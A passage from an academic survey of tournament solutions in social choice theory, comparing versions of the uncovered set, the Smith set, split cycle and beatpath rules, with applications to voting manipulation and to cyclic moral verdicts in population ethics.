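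Each member of the uncaptured set can reach any option that beats it in at most three steps. To see why, suppose that q beats p but a permitted deletion removes that win and leaves p undominated. If the win were restored, transitivity would have to require another win that isn't in the original relation. So some option s, which is either q or still above q, doesn't beat some option r, which is either p or still below p. This gives a path from p to r to s to q. The step from r to s is a win or a tie, and any other steps are wins. Duggan shows that the converse also holds. In a tournament, the uncaptured set therefore consists of the options that reach every other in at most three wins, which is the rule for k = 3 in Costa's family.

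*Negative transitivity* is stronger still. It requires that if p doesn't beat q and q doesn't beat r, then p doesn't beat r. Options then fall into levels, where each option beats everything on lower levels and ties with everything else on its own. If the remaining wins have this form, the options in the top k levels form a dominating set for any k. Dominating sets are nested, so there is only one minimal deletion, and the top level it leaves is the Smith set. In the example, this deletion removes both wins.

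The following table compares the versions on four menus. The last column uses the ranking of 100 options whose top and bottom tie.

| Rule | {x, y, z} | The same, but y ties with z | {x, y, z, w} | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz set | x | x, z | x | 1 |
| Untrapped set | x | x, z | x, z, w | 1 |
| Gillies uncovered set | x, z | x, z | x, z, w | 1, 100 |
| Bordes uncovered set | x, y | x, z | all | 1, 2 |
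| McKelvey uncovered set | all | x, z | all | 1, 2, 100 |
| Deep uncovered set | all | all | all | 1, 2, 100 |
| Uncaptured set | all | x, z | all | all |
| Smith set | all | all | all | all |

### Does any version have the best claim?

The answer depends partly on why a pair has no winner. If two options haven't met yet, it makes sense to keep every option that could still be chosen once they do. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein (2014), in *Extending Tournament Solutions*, define a *conservative extension* of this kind for any tournament rule. It keeps every option that the rule chooses under at least one way of turning the ties into wins. In the example, a win for x over z would leave x as the only choice, but a win for z would complete the cycle, so the extension keeps all three.

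For the top cycle, this extension is the Smith set. If steps of wins and ties lead from p to every other option, one can turn the ties on a tree of such steps into wins that lead away from p, as in the earlier argument about missing results. For the uncovered set, it is the deep version. One can make p uncovered by turning p's own ties into wins and letting the options p now beats win their ties against the options that beat p, and these changes never conflict.

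The deep set's main fault then looks less serious. In the case where y ties with z and all four voters prefer x to y, suppose a fifth ballot arrives that ranks the options y, z, x. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, and y is no longer Pareto-dominated. Brandt and colleagues also prove that the conservative extension inherits many properties of the original rule, though they say that no extension is unequivocally right. If the count is final, however, y remains Pareto-dominated, and choosing it is a mistake. The Smith set has the same fault. Brandt and Lederer suggest removing Pareto-dominated options before computing the top cycle, which solves the problem when the full rankings are known.

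Among the covering versions, McKelvey's has the strongest case when ties are final, because it requires the covering option to do at least as well as the covered one against every opponent. Peris and Subiza object that the other two versions leave it unclear whether the covering option does better, and the example supports them. In the Gillies version, x covers y although y beats z and x doesn't. In the Bordes version, y covers z although y loses to x and z doesn't.

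The game in which two players each name an option also supports McKelvey's definition. In the example, a player can safely name x and z half the time each, yet the Bordes set excludes z. Duggan gives cases where the Gillies set contains no option that players use in equilibrium, and other cases where the Bordes set contains none. The McKelvey set contains every option that players use in equilibrium. Miller also finds McKelvey's definition the most authoritative, but only because researchers cite it most. That is weak support, since some of them then use another definition.

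Every covering version is still open to an objection. Cycles were the reason for accepting options that lose, but the example contains no cycle of wins. By Sen's theorem, a rule can choose just the maximal options and satisfy both contraction and expansion when wins never run in a cycle. The untrapped set does this, while McKelvey's version also accepts y and z in the example. Duggan's *shallow* version of the uncovered set, which counts only wins as steps, chooses x alone here but chooses nothing from a tied pair.

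Someone persuaded by this objection could keep only the options that are both untrapped and uncovered in McKelvey's sense. Duggan shows that every finite menu has at least one such option. The combined rule satisfies expansion because both parts do. In a tournament it is the uncovered set, and when wins don't run in a cycle it chooses exactly the maximal options. It violates the Aizerman condition, since removing y from {x, y, z} makes z acceptable. The violation seems minor here, because z's only loss was to y.

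How to extend the top cycle to comparisons with ties depends on which of its properties matter. Strong expansion and the stronger form of Condorcet transitivity both lead to the Smith set, even though a single tie can then make all 100 options acceptable. Someone who only wants a way to choose when wins run in a cycle has no reason to accept that result. The untrapped set avoids it and still satisfies expansion.

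## What the axioms cost in decisiveness

A committee that applies the top cycle or the uncovered set may be left with most of its original options. After characterising the uncovered set, Moulin therefore looks for rules that choose fewer options. Horan and Sprumont want rules that choose exactly one, because a rule that returns several options at best postpones the decision, and at worst leaves it to an improvised and possibly undemocratic tie-break. The expansion axiom is a likely cause of these large choice sets, since it can force a rule to accept an option but never to reject one.

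### Three finer rules

Copeland's rule, which picks the options with the most wins, always chooses from the uncovered set, because an option has more wins than anything it covers. In the running example it picks a and d and drops c. Dropping c violates expansion, as shown earlier.

The *Banks set*, named after Jeffrey Banks, contains every option that can win the following procedure under some order of the options. The first option starts a list, and each later one joins only if it beats everything already there. The last to join wins. With the order d, c, a, b, e, option c joins after d, a fails because it loses to d, and c wins. Option b can never win, because it cannot join a list that contains a or d, and a would join any list that lacks d. Moulin explains that the procedure gives the outcome of a series of pairwise votes when the voters look ahead and vote strategically.

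The *minimal covering set*, due to Bhaskar Dutta, is the smallest set in which any outside option would be covered if it were added. Dutta proved that exactly one such set always exists.

On the full menu of the running example, the Banks set and the minimal covering set are both the same as the uncovered set. They differ in the ten-option tournament built earlier, which adds a copy of each option. Each copy beats its original and loses to the other four originals.

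| Rule | Choice from the five options | Choice from the ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d | all ten |
| Uncovered set | a, c, d | a, b, c, d, e |
| Banks set | a, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| Minimal covering set | a, c, d | a, c, d |
| Copeland's rule | a, d | a, d |

A rule that is strictly finer than the uncovered set leaves out an uncovered option in at least one case. By Moulin's theorem, such a rule must violate expansion if it satisfies neutrality, independence and Condorcet consistency.

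The proof of the theorem also shows where the violation occurs. Here a′ is the copy of a, b′ is the copy of b, and so on. In the ten-option tournament, e beats a′, a′ beats a, and a beats e. The same holds with b, c or d in place of a, and e, a′ and e′ also form a cycle. Together, these five three-option cycles contain all ten options, and any rule that satisfies the first three axioms accepts e from each cycle. Expansion then requires the rule to accept e from all ten options, but none of the three finer rules does.

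Some readers will prefer the finer rules here, since e loses to a, b, c and d and is chosen only because it beats copies. That is a reason to doubt expansion itself. A rule that gives up expansion can also satisfy the set version of contraction, which the uncovered set violates. The minimal covering set does, since Brandt shows that removing rejected options never changes it.

### A winner that loses to every other uncovered option

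Copeland's rule is the easiest of the three to compute and explain, but it can give an odd result. Moulin shows this with 13 options, four strong (A, B, C and D) and nine weak. B beats C, C beats D, D beats B, and all three beat A. The weak options come in three groups of three, and A beats all nine. The other results are as follows.

| Weak group | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| First | B, second group | A, C, D, third group |
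| Second | C, third group | A, B, D, first group |
| Third | D, first group | A, B, C, second group |

Within each group, the three options form a cycle. A has nine wins, B, C and D have eight each, and each weak option has five, so Copeland's rule chooses A alone. But the uncovered set is {A, B, C, D}, because D covers the first group, B the second and C the third. A beats only the nine covered options and loses to B, C and D.

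The uncovered set accepts all four options, as does every other rule that satisfies the four axioms. The Banks set and the minimal covering set both reject A and choose B, C and D. Someone who wants a more decisive rule has to decide between refinements of the uncovered set that can select entirely different options.

Whether A deserves to win depends on how much its nine wins over weak opponents should count. In a league, consistently beating weak teams is part of being good. In a committee, however, members can propose extra options, and A wins under Copeland's rule only because of the nine weak proposals. Without them, A would lose to all three rivals.

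Such a complete reversal can happen only when there are many options. Moulin proves that with 12 or fewer options, at least one Copeland winner belongs to the top cycle of the uncovered options, and that with nine or fewer, every Copeland winner does.

### Large random tournaments

Results on random tournaments give the strongest mathematical support for the complaint about size. In the main model of *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, chance decides each pairwise comparison independently. The probabilities can differ from pair to pair and need not follow any ranking of the options by strength. The only restriction is that each option in a pair has at least some probability p of winning.

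Take two options x and y. Any third option z gives x a chance of at least p² of reaching y in two wins, by beating z while z beats y. With n options, there are n − 2 candidates for z, so the chance that they all fail is at most (1 − p²)ⁿ⁻². There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of options, and the uncovered set excludes something only if one of these pairs has no chain of one or two wins. The probability of this is therefore at most

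n(n − 1)(1 − p²)ⁿ⁻².

With 100 options and p = 0.4, the bound is less than 1 in 2,000. So if favourites win at most 60% of the time, the uncovered set almost certainly contains every option. With 1,000 options, the bound is below 1 in 7,000 even if favourites win up to 85% of the time.

As n grows, the probability that the uncovered set contains every option approaches 1 if p is at least c√(log n / n), for any constant c above √2. This threshold is close to the best possible, because if the options have an order of strength and a weaker option beats a stronger one with probability at most 0.6√(log n / n), the uncovered set almost surely excludes something. The threshold for the top cycle is much lower, of order 1/n, so even rare upsets are enough to put every option in it.

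Every rule that satisfies Moulin's four axioms selects all the alternatives in the uncovered set, so no such rule can narrow the choice further.

Expansion rules out decisive choices in large tournaments where every pair is decided by a fair coin toss, but some rules without expansion are no more decisive. The Banks set and the minimal covering set also choose every option with high probability in these tournaments, according to earlier results cited in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*. Copeland's rule is unlikely to do so. The *bipartisan set* consists of the options that players use in equilibrium in the game where each names an option, and it contains half of all options on average.

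How much this matters in practice depends on whether real comparisons resemble the model. A large electorate can turn a slight advantage into a near-certain win. If each of 101 voters independently prefers the stronger of two options with probability 60%, the weaker one gets a majority only about 2% of the time. With 100 options, such upsets are far too rare for the bound above to apply. Real voters also have rankings, which makes the results of different pairs depend on each other. Brandt and Seedig ran simulations with more realistic voters and with empirical data, and found that most of the eleven rules they tested were much more selective than the theory for coin tosses would lead one to expect.

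### Small uncovered sets in assignment problems

The uncovered set is very selective in the problem of assigning one house to each person, which *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* studies. The paper computes the uncovered set for all 9,078,630 combinations of rankings that five people can have, counting combinations that differ only in labelling as one. For seven people, who have 5,040 possible assignments, it uses 1,000 combinations drawn at random, with every ranking equally likely.

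Because assignments can tie, the paper used the Gillies, Bordes and McKelvey versions of the uncovered set. With five people, the most common size was two assignments for all three versions. With seven, it was still two for Bordes and McKelvey, but four for Gillies. These figures aren't averages, but two of 5,040 assignments is far fewer than in the nearly complete top cycles described earlier.

All three versions satisfy expansion, so expansion alone doesn't make the chosen set large. The theorem on random tournaments doesn't apply here, because the comparisons are far from independent. With five people, five rankings determine all 7,140 comparisons between the 120 assignments. Small groups also often have an assignment that nothing beats. Under the Gillies version, such an assignment covers everything it beats, which helps explain why this version was the most selective on average.

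A small choice set isn't always a good one, however. An assignment is *rank-maximal* if it gives as many people as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second, and so on. Checks show that every rank-maximal assignment is uncovered when there are up to five people. But in one example with seven people, only two assignments are uncovered, and both leave someone with their fourth choice or worse. The rule excludes another assignment that would give everyone one of their top three choices, which a group that cares most about its worst-off member would prefer.

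### Using the size of each majority

The theorem behind these limits assumes that a rule uses only which option wins each pair. Split cycle also uses the *margin*, the number of voters on the winning side minus the number on the losing side. It discards the narrowest win or wins in every cycle. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022) call the remaining wins *defeats* in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, and the rule chooses the undefeated options.

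With the original three voters, it chooses a, c and d from the full menu, like the uncovered set. Now keep the same ten wins but suppose that a larger electorate produces these margins among the first four options:

- c beats d by 6, and d beats a and b by 6 each
- a and b each beat c by 4
- a beats b by 2

Split cycle discards the smallest win in each cycle: a's over c in the cycle of a, c and d; b's over c in the cycle of b, c and d; and a's over b in the cycle of all four. After that, c defeats d, d defeats a and b, and nothing defeats c. Split cycle therefore chooses c alone, the one uncovered option that Copeland's rule rejects.

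It does this without violating expansion. Moulin's lower bound no longer applies, because his proof relies on a rule accepting all three options in any cycle of three. Renaming the options preserves the wins in such a cycle but not their margins, so a rule that uses margins can treat the three differently.

Margins can make the rule more decisive only when they differ. With the 20 voters described earlier, every result is 11 votes to 9, so split cycle discards every win that is part of a cycle. It then chooses the whole top cycle of a, b, c and d, including b, which the uncovered set excludes. Margins are also available only when the comparisons come with some measure of strength.

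There is also a limit to how decisive a rule of this kind can be. Holliday and Pacuit had shown that split cycle recognises as many defeats as possible under six axioms, five of them standard. The sixth, *Coherent IIA*, requires that if x defeats y in an election, x still defeats y after other candidates are removed or other margins shrink, as long as each voter compares x and y as before. Like the restriction in local rationalizability, this means that a defeat survives when other options disappear.

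Ding and colleagues add two axioms to the original six, and only split cycle satisfies all eight. One requires x to defeat y if a majority prefers x to y and no cycle contains both. The other requires that if y doesn't defeat x, adding a voter who ranks x above y doesn't make y defeat x. Anyone who wants to exclude more than split cycle does must therefore reject at least one of the original six axioms.

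### A single choice through a fixed priority

Horan and Sprumont's two-stage rule satisfies expansion, uses only the wins and always chooses exactly one option. But it isn't neutral, because an option that loses to one with higher priority drops out before the final choice.

They show that, among rules that choose a single option, these are exactly the ones that satisfy expansion, independence and two further conditions. The first forbids a rule that chooses x from {x, y} and from some larger menu to choose y from any menu in between. The second requires the option the rule chooses to beat the one it would choose if every pairwise result were reversed.

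An option chosen by the two-stage rule also stays chosen if its results improve. The rule can be compared with a series of pairwise votes that uses the same priority order, with higher-priority options entering later. If the two methods select different winners, a majority prefers the two-stage rule's winner.

But the priority order can matter as much as the votes. Changing it can make any member of the top cycle win, but no option outside it. In the running example, the order b, c, d, a, e selects b, as shown earlier, and starting the same cycle from a, c or d makes that option win. Anyone who can choose the order after seeing the results therefore has as much power as someone who sets the agenda.

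This is less worrying if the committee fixes the order in advance for a reason, such as cost, because the order then reflects a view about the options that the votes don't contain. Without such a reason, the outcome depends on an arbitrary list, which neutrality was meant to prevent.

### Resistance to manipulation

Brandt and Lederer defend large choice sets on different grounds. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if a rule always chooses a single option, at least three options can win, and voters can never gain by misreporting their preferences, then the rule is a dictatorship. Brandt and Lederer show that when rules may choose sets, the top cycle avoids this problem and, under mild conditions, is the only rule that does.

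The result depends on what counts as a gain when the outcome is a set. Suppose a false ballot changes the choice from Y to X. On the definition they use, due to Peter Fishburn, the voter gains if two things hold:

- the voter prefers every option in X but not in Y to every option in Y
- the voter prefers every option in X to every option in Y but not in X

One justification is that a chairperson will later pick from the set, using an order that the voter doesn't know. The voter then gains if no such order makes the new set worse and at least one makes it better. This test is cautious, so a voter who ranks three options doesn't count as gaining when the chosen set changes from their first and third choices to their second alone.

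An example from the paper shows how a decisive rule can fail even this test. Five voters rank three options. Two rank them u, v, w, two rank them w, u, v, and the fifth ranks them v, w, u. Then u beats v by four votes to one, while v beats w and w beats u by three to two. Split cycle discards the two narrow wins and chooses u and w. The fifth voter, who prefers w to u, can gain by reporting w, v, u instead, because w then beats both other options and wins alone.

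Under the top cycle, honest ballots give {u, v, w}, and the same false ballot again leaves only w. But the fifth voter loses v, their favourite, so the change doesn't count as a gain. The manipulation fails here because the top cycle includes more options when the ballots are honest.

To see why this always works, let Y be the top cycle when everyone votes honestly, and let X be the top cycle after one voter casts a false ballot that supposedly helps them.

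- *X contains nothing new.* The voter prefers everything in X to the options that drop out, so an honest ballot already gives X as much support against them as any ballot can. X beats them after the lie, so it must also beat them under honest voting. X is then a dominating set smaller than Y, although Y is the smallest.
- *X contains new options.* The voter prefers these to everything in Y, so no false ballot can give them more support against Y. Y therefore still beats them after the lie. A dominating set that includes them must then include all of Y, and Y alone would be a smaller one.

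The converse is much harder to prove. Brandt and Lederer's theorem covers voters with strict rankings and electorates of any finite size, and it allows majority ties. The top cycle in the theorem is therefore the Smith set. It is the only rule that cannot be manipulated in Fishburn's sense and also satisfies three conditions:

- *Pairwiseness.* The choice depends only on the majority margins.
- *Homogeneity.* Replacing every voter with the same number of identical copies doesn't change the choice.
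- *Set non-imposition.* Every non-empty set of options is the choice for some combination of rankings.

The last condition excludes more permissive rules, such as choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one and everything otherwise. A related theorem replaces it with neutrality and the requirement that each option can win alone. Under these conditions, every non-manipulable rule chooses a dominating set, which must contain the top cycle. Any pairwise rule that meets the conditions and is more decisive than the top cycle can therefore be manipulated. The theorem also implies that the non-manipulable rules do not depend on the size of the margins, although pairwise rules are allowed to use them.

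When there are no majority ties, voters cannot manipulate the uncovered set if there are four or fewer options, but they sometimes can if there are five or more.

Brandt and Lederer suggest removing Pareto-dominated options before taking the top cycle. This method still resists manipulation, although it is no longer pairwise. In the running example it chooses a, c and d, the same as the uncovered set. Reversing the two steps makes manipulation possible again.

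### How many results justify a choice

Both rules also make it easy to justify accepting an option. Contet and colleagues show that, on a menu of n options, n − 1 results are enough to guarantee that an option is in the uncovered set, the same number as for the top cycle. In the running example, four results establish that c is uncovered: c beats d and e, and d beats a and b.

Rejecting a covered option takes no more comparisons. To show that a covers b, we need to know that a beats b and that, for each other option, either a beats it or it beats b. Here it is enough to know that a beats b, c and e, and that d beats b.

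Confirming a Copeland winner can take many more results, because a voter has to check that no rival has a higher score. Suppose five options form a circle in which each beats the next two. Each option has two wins, so all five are Copeland winners. To confirm one of them, a voter needs to know that each of the other four has lost at least twice, which takes eight of the ten results. Four results are enough to show that the same option is uncovered. With 100 options, showing that an option is uncovered takes 99 results, while confirming a Copeland winner can take up to 4,851 of the 4,950.

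## Cyclic reasons in ethics and practical choice

A dominance relation can also record moral verdicts. One act beats another if an agent with only those two acts available ought to choose the first, and the acts tie if the agent may choose either. A choice function then specifies which acts are permissible on larger menus. An agent can pick any one of several permissible acts, so indecisiveness matters less here than it does for a committee. But a rule can still err by permitting wrong acts or forbidding innocent ones. The requirement that a choice never be empty also becomes a moral claim, because it means that the agent always has something permissible to do, which anyone who believes in moral dilemmas will deny.

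### How moral comparisons form a cycle

Many philosophers accept the *Asymmetry*, the view that we ought not to create people whose lives would be bad, but don't have to create people whose lives would be good. Thomas (2019) shows in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* how this view can lead to a cycle. In the following example, the numbers measure how well each life goes, and x, y and z now stand for three acts.

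| Act | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | never exists | never exists |
| y | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| z | 95 | 125 | 125 |

Act y beats x because it is better for Adam and gives Eve and Cain good lives. Act z beats y because the same people exist in both and are better off on average in z. But z is worse than x for Adam, and the agent has no duty to create Eve and Cain. If their good lives can't make up for Adam's loss, x beats z, which completes the cycle.

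Thomas leaves open whether they can. On a *hard* version of the Asymmetry, creating good lives never justifies making people who exist anyway worse off. On a *soft* version, it can justify doing so but is never required, so x and z tie. Thomas's soft formulas never produce a cycle, because one act beats another only if it yields more total welfare, and total welfare can't rise at every step of a cycle.

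Some philosophers object that "better than" must be transitive. Thomas agrees, and partly for that reason describes the cycle in terms of what to choose rather than what is better. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, give a similar reply and add that when the menu contains other options, a verdict about a pair is only tentative. This last point fits the earlier case for giving up contraction.

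Herlitz (2020) argues in *Nondeterminacy, cycles and rational choice* that cycles can also arise when values are only roughly comparable, so that neither of two options is better but they aren't equally good. Kollin and colleagues give an example with two people, where the effect on the second person depends on an event whose probability the agent can't estimate at all.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 if the event happens | Person 2 if it doesn't |
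|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| q | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| r | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The agent can't tell whether p or q is better for Person 2. On the view Kollin and colleagues defend, the agent should set Person 2 aside and choose p for Person 1's sake. For the same reason, q beats r. But r is better than p for Person 2 by at least 8 whatever happens, which outweighs Person 1's loss of 2, so r beats p.

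The flat-hunter described earlier, who prefers whichever flat does better on more criteria, shows another source of cycles. In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz argues that transitivity can fail even if values never change with context, as long as they have several dimensions that don't simply add up.

### Replacing "choose the best"

If every act loses to another, the instruction to choose the best permits nothing. Thomas reports that Schwartz proposed a replacement in 1972, now known as the Schwartz set. Deliberation can be treated as a series of moves, each from one act to another that the agent ought to choose over it. The rule forbids an act if deliberation can lead from it to another act from which there is no way back. The rule always permits something, and an agent who follows it can answer any critic, because every line of reasoning that leads away from a permitted act eventually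 leads back to it.

Herlitz has suggested this rule too, along with a form of uncovered choice. The published definition of uncovered choice contained a mistake, and Herlitz told Thomas that it should have described McKelvey's version of the uncovered set. Even someone who accepts all the verdicts in a cycle has no reason to choose an act when another act beats it and does at least as well against everything else.

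### The value pump

Now add an act x−, the same as x except that Adam's life is worth 99. On Thomas's simplest hard version, the reason for choosing one act over another here is as strong as the gain in total welfare to the people who exist under both.

| Comparison | Strength |
|---|---|
| y beats x | 5 |
| z beats y | 30 |
| x beats z | 5 |
| x beats x− | 1 |
| y beats x− | 6 |
| x− beats z | 4 |

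Thomas's diagram has 10 where this table has 30 but is otherwise the same. An agent who starts with x and follows the verdicts one pair at a time will switch to y, then z, then x−, a worse version of the original act. With further small penalties, the switching can continue until Adam is a million units worse off.

Suppose instead that all four acts are available at once. The pattern of wins is the same as in the voting example, with x, x−, z and y in place of a, b, c and d. The top cycle permits x− because x− beats z, z beats y and y beats x. If the menu includes the whole spiral, the top cycle permits every act on it, however bad for Adam, which Thomas rightly finds unacceptable.

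The uncovered set excludes x−, because x beats both x− and z, the only act that x− beats. It excludes the rest of the spiral for the same reason. Adam exists under every act, so lowering his welfare by 1 makes an act weaker by 1 against every alternative. Each original act therefore covers its worsened copies, and only x, y and z remain.

This example also strengthens the case for stopping at chains of two wins. In the vote, the best reason to reject b was that every voter preferred a. Here there are no voters, but there is a similar reason to reject x−, because choosing x instead is better for Adam and affects nobody else.

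Thomas doesn't address choices made in sequence, but Kollin and colleagues do. In their version, the agent starts with x and can swap it for x− immediately, for z later, or for y at the end. An agent who reasons backwards would take y at the end, so they would take z before that, and so they would take x− at the start. Thomas notes that the Schwartz rule is compatible with this backward reasoning and attributes the rule's acceptance of x− to this.

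If the agent instead applies the uncovered set to complete plans at the outset, this rules out the plan that ends in x−. Kollin and colleagues hesitate to rely on this approach, because it may later require the agent to choose against their own ranking. They propose first discarding any plan the agent would have a clear reason to abandon, counting only comparisons that hold without disregarding anyone, and then ranking the remaining plans.

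### Moral choice as a tournament between complaints

One natural theory of the Asymmetry tells agents to minimise total harm, where the harm to a person is how much better off they could have been. Thomas tests it on an example from Jacob Ross:

| Act | Adam | Eve | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | never exists | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | −200 | 100 | 220 |

The theory requires act 1, although act 2 beats each of the other two in pairwise comparison. It rules out act 2 because Eve could have had 100, even though she could have had it only under an act that is terrible for Adam.

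Abelard Podgorski avoids this by treating each complaint as relative to a single alternative. Thornley sets out the rules in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*. A person who would exist under either of two acts can complain about the one that is worse for them. A person with a bad life can complain relative to an act under which they wouldn't exist. People who never exist can't complain, and creating good lives can answer other people's complaints. One act defeats another if it leaves weaker unanswered complaints. An act is permissible if no other act both defeats it and defeats everything it defeats.

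Podgorski therefore uses Bordes's version of the uncovered set, as do Kollin and colleagues, while Herlitz intended McKelvey's. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2024) write in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* that Podgorski values the principle that "losers cannot dislodge winners", meaning that adding an impermissible act to the menu should never make a permissible one wrong. This is the Aizerman condition, and it has clear moral appeal.

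But Podgorski's theory doesn't need covering to deal with cycles, because under these rules an act defeats another only if it yields more total welfare, so defeats never form a cycle. The theory could permit every undefeated act, as Thomas's 2022 theory does according to Campbell and Kaczmarek. The two theories differ only because acts can tie.

### Three objections with the same shape

Thomas objects to Herlitz's rule in cases where the top act beats the middle one, the middle beats the bottom one, and the top and bottom tie, as in the earlier example with four voters. McKelvey's version permits all three acts, but Thomas thinks the middle one should be wrong. Thomas admits that intuitions about such an abstract case are fragile, but later critics have given concrete examples. The following three cases all have this pattern on Podgorski's definition of defeat. Anyone not listed never exists.

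| Case | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornley | Amy 100 | Amy 0, Bobby 2 | Bobby 1 |
| Campbell and Kaczmarek, first case | Barney 0, Betty 1,000 | Barney 1,001, Betty −1,000 | Barney 0 |
| Campbell and Kaczmarek, second case | George −100, Jane 202 | George 101, Jane 0 | George 100 |

Podgorski's rule permits the top and middle acts. In Thornley's case, the agent may therefore leave Amy with 0 when she could have had 100, only because a third act would make Bobby's life slightly worse. In the second case, the agent may give Betty a terrible life when she could have had an excellent one, and the objection applies however large the numbers are. Both cases are strong objections to Bordes's and McKelvey's versions.

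A rule that permits only undefeated acts excludes the middle act but has a problem in the third case. When only the top and bottom acts are available, the agent may give George 100. If the agent could also give him 101, the rule requires the act that gives him −100. Campbell and Kaczmarek call this absurd. The Schwartz rule gives the same result because the case contains no cycle.

Gillies's version permits the top and bottom acts, so it avoids all three of these verdicts. It also satisfies the Aizerman condition. But suppose the bottom act gives Person 1 a life of −10, the middle act gives Persons 1 and 2 lives of 10 each, and the top act gives them −11 and 100. The pattern is the same, so Gillies's version permits the bottom act, which gives Person 1 a bad life, when the middle act would have given two people good ones.

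Campbell and Kaczmarek use cases like this to prove that no theory based on avoiding harm can satisfy three plausible principles together. The first forbids the bottom act because everyone who would exist has a bad life that the middle act would make good. The second forbids the middle act if Person 2 could have had a sufficiently better life. Under the third, the top act can't be required, because it isn't required when the bottom act is the only alternative and it is even worse for Person 1. But if the other two acts are forbidden, the top act is required.

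They conclude that the idea of harm avoidance is at fault, which also gives defenders of the uncovered set a reply. If agents had a duty to create very good lives, the top act would beat the bottom one and become the Condorcet winner, so every version of the uncovered set would choose only that act. The objections may therefore count against the tie rather than against covering. But Podgorski can't give this reply, because the tie follows from the Asymmetry.

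The Smith set and the deep uncovered set also fare badly in an even simpler case. Suppose the agent can create no one, create Eve with a good life, or create her with a life that is 10 units better. The better life beats the worse one, and creating no one ties with both. As in the earlier example with this pattern, the Smith set and the deep uncovered set permit all three acts, including creating Eve with the worse life. The Schwartz set and the other three versions of the uncovered set exclude that act, which matches the usual verdict.

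### Weighing the strength of reasons

Thomas's other objection is that covering ignores how strong the reasons are. In the cycle of x, y and z, the reason to choose z over y has a strength of 30, and the other two reasons have strengths of only 5. Thomas thinks the agent ought to avoid y, but the uncovered set permits y. The case of George and Jane is a more vivid example. On the hard version of the Asymmetry, giving George 100 beats giving him −100 by 200, and the other two comparisons have strengths of only 1. The three acts form a cycle, so every version of the uncovered set permits giving George −100.

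In the 2019 paper, Thomas prefers the *beatpath* rule, which Markus Schulze developed for elections. The rule compares chains of reasons that lead from one act to another, with each chain only as strong as its weakest step. An act is wrong if the strongest chain from it to some other act is stronger than any chain from that other act back to it.

In the value-pump example, the direct reason for moving from y to z has strength 30, while the chain back through x has strength 5, so y is wrong. The strongest chain from x− to x has strength 5, and the strongest chain back has strength 4, so x− is wrong too. The rule permits x and z. In George's case, it forbids the act that gives him −100.

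Thomas discusses a proposal by Vong that adds up the strengths. This is simpler, but the total depends on how finely one divides the options. If three acts form a cycle with equal strengths, Vong's rule permits all of them. If the menu also includes a copy of one act, differing only in that the agent twitches her nose, the rule requires the act that beats both the original and the copy. The beatpath rule still permits every act in the cycle.

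The best defence of the uncovered set is that it needs only a verdict on each pair, and strengths aren't always available. Thomas acknowledges that a complete ordering of strengths is assumed in the proof that the beatpath rule always permits something. That assumption is least secure in the cases that concern Herlitz, where values are only roughly comparable. Where strengths are available, though, this defence gives no reason to ignore them, and the beatpath rule handles the hard version of George's case better.

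### Which axioms suit permissibility?

The axiom that every undominated act is permissible seems secure, because nobody can name another act that the agent ought to have chosen instead. Thomas accepts this axiom but denies that, when there are undominated acts, *only* they are permissible. Suppose the agent could choose x, y or z, or create no one, and creating no one ties with each of the others. Creating no one is then the only undominated act, but it is implausible that the agent must choose it.

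The axiom that forbids any act that loses to every other act is at least as convincing. Thomas tests it by adding an act that creates only Abel, with a slightly bad life. This act loses to each of x, y and z, but only by 1. A rule that selects the act whose largest loss is smallest would require it, because x, y and z each lose to another act by at least 5. Thomas had long found that rule attractive but rejects it, partly for this reason. The top cycle, the uncovered set and the beatpath rule all forbid the added act.

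Expansion also has moral appeal. An act that is permissible on some menu, and also in a straight choice against a new act, shouldn't become wrong when the new act is added to the menu. The beatpath rule violates expansion. Suppose three acts form a cycle with equal strengths, and a fourth beats one of them and ties with the other two. The rule permits only the fourth act, although the two that tie with it are each permissible in a choice among the first three and in a straight choice against the fourth.

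A rule can respect the strength of reasons and still satisfy expansion, however. Split cycle does, and like the beatpath rule, it permits only x and z in the value-pump example.

Contraction is harder to give up in ethics than in voting. *Nondeterminacy and reasonable choice* (Herlitz 2022) suggests that if rough comparability makes otherwise acceptable ways of choosing violate basic requirements such as contraction, then reasons arguably can't be only roughly comparable. The earlier defence still applies when acts form a cycle, since each act loses to another and the agent must do something. It doesn't apply to Thornley's case, because giving Amy 100 is undefeated throughout. Yet under Podgorski's rule, an agent who wants to leave her with 0 can make that permissible by arranging for a third act to be available.
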